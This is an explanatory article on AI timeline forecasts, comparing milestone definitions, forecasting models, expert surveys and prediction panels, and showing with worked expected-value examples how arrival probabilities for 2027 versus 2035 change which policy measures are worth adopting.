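# AI timeline forecasts and policy priorities: how arrival by 2027 or by 2035 changes what is worth doing

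## How a probability over arrival dates enters a policy decision

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters disagree by decades, and most give a wide range themselves. Governments, companies and charities have to act anyway, and what they can usefully do depends on the date. For example, a new chip factory takes years to build, so it may be finished too late to matter if AI arrives soon. If AI arrives later, a rule written around today's leading AI companies may fit badly because other companies may lead by then.

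Six kinds of decision are especially sensitive to timing: buying computing hardware now, selling AI chips to China, restricting the machines that make chips, subsidising chip factories at home, passing laws that regulate or slow AI development, and putting money and people into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. A measure can look wise if AI transforms the world in 2027 and pointless if that happens in 2035, or the reverse. Nobody knows the date, so the decision has to rest on probabilities over many dates. The calculation is short, but much of the difficulty lies in first defining what counts as arrival.

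### Milestones with similar names

The broadest term is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines the AI by its effect on history and leaves open what kind of system it is. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

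Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave more concrete thresholds in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. He counts AI as transformative once it changes civilisation on a large scale. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this point because most plans need to produce results before it. The critical year is the one in which AI reaches this point, and a resource or rule must already be working by then to affect the outcome.

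Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined by what a system can do rather than by its effects. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with human psychological tests adapted to machines across ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, notes that this one requires parity in every domain, so a system with one deep gap fails however strong it is elsewhere. The paper also finds the definition unclear on whether performing well when prompted is enough. Others set a much lower threshold. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that the best AI at the time already qualified.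 He would set the threshold a bit higher, but agrees that the matter is debatable.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely given up the word for this reason. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of narrower milestones, two of which matter most for policy. The lower is the Automated Coder, which, as the project worded it in August 2026, exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The higher is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make that testable, the project imagines placing the system in the present with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

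Takeoff is the period of fast progress that many forecasters expect once AI does most AI research. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from fully automated AI research to superintelligence within months, while others stall until more computing power is available. Tom Davidson, in work for Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff differently, as the period from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them. Someone who predicts a three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense and someone who predicts three years from Automated Coder to superintelligence are therefore predicting the length of different periods.

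Forecast dates for different milestones are therefore not directly comparable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, but TED-AI later, so which of them has "shorter timelines" depends on the milestone.

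There is also no fixed delay between the date an AI capability appears and the date AI changes the world. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from the data centre to a brilliant graduate who still lacks the relationships and tacit knowledge that senior jobs demand. He thinks catching up might take six months or 20 years, depending on the job. On that view, the world changes well after the capability appears. But large changes could also come first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches one path on which AI speeds up the economy and scientific research before any explosion in AI capabilities, and another on which it first changes how people find information and make decisions.

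Forecasts also differ in their political assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its dates that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. A forecaster who allows for government intervention should give later dates, even if they agree with the project about the technology.

### Reading one skewed curve

A timeline distribution assigns a probability to each possible arrival date of one milestone. Most such curves rise steeply to a peak in the near future, then have a long tail of later dates. Ord uses the example of an early 2026 forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo has since updated the forecast, but the earlier version still illustrates the shape.

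Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year for TED-AI to arrive, was 2028. The cumulative probability of arrival by then was only 27%, so he thought it much more likely than not that 2028 would pass without TED-AI. His median, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before that range and a 10% chance of arrival after it.

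The most likely arrival date also depends on whether the forecast is divided into years or longer periods. The most likely year in the same forecast fell in the current US presidential term, but the forecast gave that term as a whole a 28% chance, compared with 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

A phrase such as "AGI by 2035" can also be read as a cumulative claim, which includes earlier dates such as 2027, or as a claim about 2035 alone. If a forecaster gives 10% by the end of 2027 and 55% by the end of 2035, the probability of arrival between 2028 and 2035 is 45%, while the probability of arrival in 2035 itself might be 4%. Careful writers also confuse the two. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from January 2026, labels its middle scenario as full automation of AI research "by the end of 2035", but describes a world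 in which today's AI has had a decade to spread through the economy, which fits only an arrival close to 2035.

Dividing the possible arrival dates into three windows that do not overlap avoids the confusion. The early window runs to the end of 2027, the middle window from the start of 2028 to the end of 2035, and the late window covers everything afterwards. Their probabilities add up to 100% if "never" counts as late. As of December 2026, less than 13 months of the early window remain, which is too little time for many policies to have an effect within it.

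Before sorting forecasts of different ages into arrival windows, analysts need to correct for the time that has passed without the milestone. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gave 10% to arrival during 2026 and 15% to arrival during 2027. If 2026 ends without the milestone, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.9 raises the figure for 2027 to about 17%, even if the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

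### What a measure is worth

With the windows in place, the value of a policy measure is a weighted sum:

value = sum over dates of (probability of arrival at that date) × (leverage at that date) × (share of the measure's effect present at that date)

Leverage is how much difference a given effort makes if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. It may be high for early dates, because few people are working on the problem, or for later ones, because there is time to build resources and understanding. Forethought uses the word more broadly, to mean a strategy's whole expected impact in a given scenario. Splitting that impact into leverage and the last factor helps separate the effect of the situation from that of the policy measure itself.

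That last factor depends on a measure's lead time and its decay. Lead time is the delay between adopting the measure and its first effect. Decay is the loss of effect afterwards, as equipment ages, people find ways round a rule, or the companies and officials it relied on lose their positions. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord gives the example of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take too long if the first group is right, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the second group is right, a town that only planned an evacuation will have wasted years it could have spent building the earthworks.

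For a single project, the calculation can be very simple. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. A forecaster who put that chance at 50% would halve the book's value, but that is still no reason to drop a project several times better than the alternatives.

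The formula simplifies by treating arrival as a single moment and assuming a measure either works by then or doesn't. A post in the newsletter Multiplier objects to thinking of timelines as a deadline, since the important decisions about AI fall in the years before and after any milestone, and some have probably been made already. An easy fix is to replace the probability of arrival in each year with the share of important decisions expected in that year. This gives later years more weight, because many choices about how to use powerful AI come after it exists.

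### A quick measure and a slow one

An invented example shows how much the probabilities matter. Suppose AI can arrive one, five or 14 years after December 2026, which puts one date in each window, and that leverage is the same at all three dates. A quick measure reaches its full value of 1 after six months, and its value then halves every two years. A slow measure does nothing for four years and is worth 0.5 from then on. Two forecasters, one who thinks early arrival is more likely and one who thinks late arrival is, must each choose one of the measures.

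| Arrival after | Effect of quick measure | Effect of slow measure | Early-leaning forecast | Late-leaning forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 years | 0.21 | 0.50 | 35% | 45% |
| 14 years | 0.01 | 0.50 | 15% | 52% |

The early-leaning forecaster scores the quick measure at 0.50 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.21 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.50, and the slow one at 0.25. The late-leaning forecaster scores the quick measure at about 0.12 and the slow one at 0.49. The forecasters agree on every fact about the measures but rank them in opposite orders, each by a wide margin.

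If arrival in one year has probability p and the later dates share the rest equally, the quick measure is worth 0.84p + 0.11(1 − p) and the slow one 0.5(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 32%, and below that the slow measure is worth more. Forecasters at 10% and 25% would therefore both choose the slow measure, while a move from 25% to 40% would switch the choice to the quick one.

The crossover moves a long way when leverage is unequal. If effort counts double when AI arrives in one year, the quick measure is the better choice once the probability of that arrival reaches about 19%, but if effort counts half, the threshold rises to about 48%. A disagreement about leverage can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about dates, although people argue about leverage far less.

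The example also shows how waiting reduces a measure's value. Ord warns governments against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't do so before the events are under way. If the early-leaning forecaster starts the slow measure two years from now, it takes effect in year six, too late to help if AI arrives in year five. Its value falls from 0.25 to less than 0.08. Waiting reduces the quick measure's value much less if AI comes late, because a government can adopt it again when the first version has worn out, although doing so takes more resources.

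### Where the median date goes wrong

Planning only for the median arrival date can lead a planner to choose the worse measure. Suppose a forecaster gives 40%, 35% and 25% to the three dates. The median is the five-year arrival, where the cumulative probability passes 50%. At that date the slow measure is worth 0.50 and the quick one 0.21, so a planner who considers only the median picks the slow one. But the quick measure has the higher expected value over the whole distribution, 0.41 to 0.30, because the slow measure is worth nothing if arrival is early, which has a 40% chance.

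A second forecaster might give 5%, 60% and 35%. The median is again five years, but this time the slow measure is better, by about 0.48 to 0.17. Forecasts with the same median can therefore favor opposite policies, so the median alone is not enough to choose between them.

Even when the median date identifies the right measure, it can give a misleading value for the runner-up. The late-leaning forecaster in the table has a median of 14 years, at which the quick measure is worth about 0.01 and seems not worth funding. Over the forecaster's full range of dates, the quick measure's expected value is more than ten times that, about a quarter of the slow measure's. A government that can afford both may therefore decide to fund the quick measure as a hedge.

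Planning only for the most likely period fails in the same way. A government that used Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast to prepare only for the next presidential term would have covered 35% of the probability. It would have nothing ready if AI arrived before that term, and it would make no use of the extra years if AI arrived after it. Ord also warns that politicians who hear that experts cannot agree may choose whichever date in the credible range suits them.

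### Measures that move the date

The formula takes the arrival probabilities as given. Most policies leave them close to where they were, but a law that slows AI development exists to change them, and scoring it by how much of its effect is "present at arrival" would miss the point. What counts is the difference between two futures:

value of delay = sum over dates of (new probability − old probability) × (how well things go if AI arrives at that date)

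Ranking the quick and slow measures only required knowing how much each would help at each date, but the last term, the value of a delay, depends on whether later arrival is better at all, and by how much. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines which arrival date would be best for people now alive. On some views, later arrival is better only up to a point. Leaving aside the risk of AI takeover, Forethought roughly estimates that the future goes best if automated AI research arrives around 2035. In its assessment, arrival in 2027 does worse mainly because a few people might seize extreme power, and arrival in 2045 does worse mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

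Delay also changes the value of every other measure. Suppose a treaty pushed all three dates in the example back by three years, to four, eight and 17 years. With the early-leaning probabilities, the slow measure would be ready in every case and its score would double to 0.50. The quick measure, if nobody renewed it, would drop from 0.50 to about 0.18. A government that expects to secure a delay should start its slow projects now, because it would get much less out of the delay without them.

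Real proposals would delay AI by far less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a rule under which companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. The rule delays TED-AI by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A five-month delay would make the slow measure ready in time only if AI would otherwise have arrived within the five months before the measure was ready. Safety research that improves a little every month would benefit somewhat from the delay whenever AI arrived.

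A delay can also do harm. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, concedes that one could provoke a backlash. He also acknowledges that it could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the forbidden threshold, ready to race when the moratorium ends. Takeoff would then be later but faster, so the term for how well things go has to reflect the conditions the delay created as well as the date.

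## Forecasts built on models of AI progress

Some forecasters get their probabilities from an explicit model. They pick a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it grows, and work out when it will reach the level a milestone requires. The AI Futures Project has published one of the most detailed of these models and has revised it several times since 2025. The latest revision, in November 2026, changed the forecast the most. The group now thinks AI will probably be able to take over AI research entirely at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

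### From a scenario to a model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of AI development from 2025 to the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading company and becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. Lifland said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors wanted a concrete scenario they found realistic, and thought it odd that nobody else had written one.

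The title of AI 2027 is easy to misread as a claim that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2027, so the authors added a clarifying note in November 2025. It explains that 2027 was their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The model behind the scenario gave December 2028, but he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

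In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model with one that covers progress from coding automation to superintelligence. The new model's forecast for full coding automation was about three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The new model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of its software. More effective compute makes AI more capable, so it does a larger share of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both speed up software improvement, which raises effective compute again. The strength of this loop determines how long takeoff lasts.

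About three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecast dates part of the way back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Nobody can directly measure how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need, so the forecasters infer it from trends they can measure. At first they used only the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls the time horizon. An AI has an 80% time horizon of four hours if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The forecasters estimate how quickly the horizon doubles and how long it must become before a company could do without its engineers.

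Small changes to these two estimates account for much of the April revision. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the remaining wait by 27% if the trend is steady. He also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the wait by another six months.

By August the AI Futures Project thought the method had huge weaknesses. It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling will take less time than the one before. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the input that controls whether doublings get faster could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

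The August update therefore added two more methods. One uses coding "uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading AI companies work with AI than without it. The authors give this method the most weight because they are less uncertain about the uplift the Automated Coder would bring than about the time horizon it would need.

The other relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many AI tests. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year in August. The authors expect revenue growth to slow soon, so their median estimate of its current rate is fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how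 much computing power a company devotes to customers.

All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and already had a date in mind. The authors concede they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen results from a simple version of the speed-up method before he set his inputs for it.

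### The speed-up calculation

The simple version needs only three numbers. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the speed-up minus 1:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(threshold − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, so the inputs imply that the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

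The 2x figure is a compromise between widely differing estimates. At the low end, METR (2026) timed open-source developers on tasks with and without late-2025 AI. AI cut the time by about 18% (a speed-up of roughly 1.2x) for developers who had been in an earlier study and by 4% (roughly 1.04x) for new recruits. Both results were also compatible with no speed-up. METR thinks these speed-ups are probably too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

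At the high end, staff in Anthropic's April 2026 survey reported an average productivity gain of 4x from Claude Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His rough guess was 1.55x for research work overall and 1.75x for research engineering. METR (2026) considered the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce, which suggests a speed-up above 2x. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of the extra code may be barely useful.

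The doubling time also comes mostly from staff surveys. The estimate from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. The comparison is rough, since the first survey gave a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second gave a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the trend was slower. The full model gives a threshold of 32x in the median case, but he lowered it to 20x because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people.

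The table changes one or two of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time and counts from August 2026. The ten-month doubling time is twice his estimate and is included as an illustration.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x today, 5-month doubling, 20x threshold | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
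| Doubling every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| 4x today | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x today | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x today | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x today, doubling every 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.04x today, doubling every 10 months | 8.9 | 89 | January 2034 |

The threshold matters least, because even a large increase adds less than one doubling. The wait is proportional to the doubling time. The starting speed-up matters most when it is close to 1x, where small differences are hardest to measure. The waits in the table span nearly seven years.

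The 1.04x rows are a little too pessimistic, since METR measured that figure with late-2025 AI. If the speed-up was 1.04x in December 2025 and its excess over 1x doubled every five months, the speed-up would have reached about 1.12x by August 2026. The Automated Coder would then arrive around August 2029 instead of April 2030.

The AI Futures Project agrees that staff at AI companies probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but argues that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate. Suppose that employees always report three times the true gain. A reported 4x (a 300% gain) would really be 2x (a 100% gain), but the gain would still double at the same rate. Correcting for the exaggeration would make the forecast date for the Automated Coder later by 1.6 doublings, or about eight months at Kokotajlo's rate. The growth rate would be overstated only if the exaggeration had also grown,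 which is possible if enthusiasm for AI tools has risen faster than their usefulness.

### Checking the scenario against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also forecast by comparing *AI 2027* with what has happened since. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

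The result depends on how the authors average the predictions. In February, grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75% and their median was 84%. A single figure for the pace also leaves out large differences between measures. In August, the speed-up that AI gives to software research lagged furthest behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

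That lag matters more than the others because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. If that speed-up falls behind, stretching the remaining timeline by a single factor gives dates that are too early. The authors also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which would further reduce the pace of progress.

Outside the technology, the scenario's record is mixed. It correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main story of early 2026, and it was roughly right that Chinese models would trail the leading American ones by about six months. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its largest measured error was in how much attention AI would get from the American public.

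### What the authors added to the model in August

All three forecasters adjusted the model's output. Kokotajlo changed it least, moving its date for the Automated Coder one month earlier to account for the 75% pace. His median for TED-AI was then no later than early 2029. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for errors in the model, but by less than in 2025, because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought that progress might slow because of a shortage of suitable training data, which the model doesn't represent separately.

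Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, made the clearest correction to its results when he published his own forecast for the first time in August. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves 20% for later dates, almost twice as much as the model did. A government that relied on the model's figures would therefore put much less weight on policies for a late arrival than one that relied on Halstead's.

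Halstead adjusted the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in both directions. He capped the length of takeoff in most simulated runs, in some at two years, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case AI research contains slow steps that the model omits.

Dates for superintelligence depend heavily on this kind of judgment. In the first version of the model, Kokotajlo's median gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years. Adding these gaps to their April medians for the Automated Coder gives superintelligence around the start of 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland, though adding medians is only approximate. In August, the group made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower by counting the time needed to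 train new models with each software improvement.

### A simpler model with later dates

METR's simpler model, from February 2026, has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It forecasts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. Its creator admires the larger model's detail and thinks some complexity is unavoidable, but argues that a model with so many inputs is harder to understand and easier to fit to the past by accident. Such a model can also be too sensitive to a few assumptions, as the jump from 2028 to 2049 shows.

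A small model may instead leave out something important. The two models also forecast different events. A company could automate all its coding well before 99% of its research, so a 2032 date for the research is compatible with an Automated Coder in 2030, which was Lifland's median that April. In early 2026, the detailed model and the simple one therefore disagreed less than their headline dates suggest. The gap is much wider now because the AI Futures Project has changed its dates in response to evidence that came after METR's model.

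### The November revision

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

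*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the main reasons to be cautious about the estimate. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, which may be easier to improve on than ordinary work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

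*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's figures to mean that AI alone has sped up AI progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Speeding up overall progress this much requires far more than a 1.7x speed-up of researchers' work, because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply. METR guessed in its July note that overall progress would double only when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November.

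The update concentrates on a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group tried several ways of dating it from the new evidence:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x acceleration now | February 2027 (median) |
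| Continuing the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The February date becomes later if the model must also match an estimated 1.2x acceleration in May 2026. After weighing all this, every author expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that on the simplest reading of METR's figures, superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds.

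Like the group's August forecasts, these probabilities assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out TED-AI in 2027, the range falls to between 28% and 52%. In the earlier example, the quick measure became the better choice once the chance of early arrival passed about 32%. The slow measure would now be the better choice under the group's lowest forecast, but the quick one would still be better under the highest.

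### Doubts about the new dates

In August, AI's effect on research was the measure furthest behind *AI 2027*, but the November update puts it five months ahead of the scenario, which is a surprisingly large change. Either AI began to help research much more within a few months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. The forecasters looked for errors in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

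Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's estimate may overstate AI's contribution to Anthropic's acceleration. He had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but researchers also use compute to run experiments, and a company would want to give them more of it if they had become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects added experiment compute to explain roughly as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does.

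He also finds the reported speed-ups implausible. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated their own speed-ups at as high as 12x. He calculates that even a true speed-up of 7x would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3x, which excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

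These arguments weaken some of the November methods more than others. The February 2027 median relies directly on the claim that AI accounts for a 1.7x acceleration. The straight-line forecast assumes only that the recent pace will continue, whatever caused it, and still gives 2027. But if extra experiments caused much of that pace, it will continue only while Anthropic can keep adding computing power at an unusual rate.

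Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. METR studied AI research, where tests often give quick and clear results, so its findings are weak evidence about whether AI will struggle in fields where good data are scarce or success is hard to define. In the AI Futures Model, this step depends mainly on more AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, likewise expects TED-AI to follow quickly, since a superhuman researcher could build its own successors. Evidence from inside AI companies cannot yet settle how long the step would take, so a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could mean TED-AI soon afterwards or years later.

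Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He rejects any policy that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and any that assumes the decisive events will happen that year and has no fallback if they don't.

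## Surveys, prediction sites and the odds for 2027 and 2035

The AI Futures Project's November forecast comes from a few people who work closely together. Surveys and prediction sites collect the views of hundreds or thousands, and most produce much later dates. Those dates depend heavily on how the organisers phrase the question, whom they ask and when people answered.

### AI researchers

For years the best-known forecasts came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 and 2023 surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, up from 738 the year before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined their answers and estimated a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.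 In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that an occupation is just a complicated task, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Most researchers had probably not thought hard enough about either question to notice the inconsistency.

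The headline year also depends on how analysts fitted a curve to each researcher's three pairs of years and probabilities, and how they combined the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and summarised them as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range describes the researchers' uncertainty much better than "2047" does.

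In a newer survey, from December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers for forecasts, one of which already looks far too late. The median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. AI has improved unusually fast at mathematics, so the respondents may have been much closer on robotics or office work.

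Results from this survey were also slow to appear. AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts uploaded the report in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this delay by surveying the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest dates for AGI, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

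The institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

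These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the panel's full forecast. Multiplying by the 80% probability that it does gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the panelist with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

Parts of the wording push the date back. An AI company could keep its strongest model for its own research, and that model would not count even if it changed the world. Panelists could also take years to agree that a system qualifies.

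Another question in the same survey deals more directly with transformative AI. The institute asked experts how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's. Their median forecast for AGI by 2039 was about 20%. An average and a median aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that some experts expect AI to transform the world without passing the panel's test for AGI.

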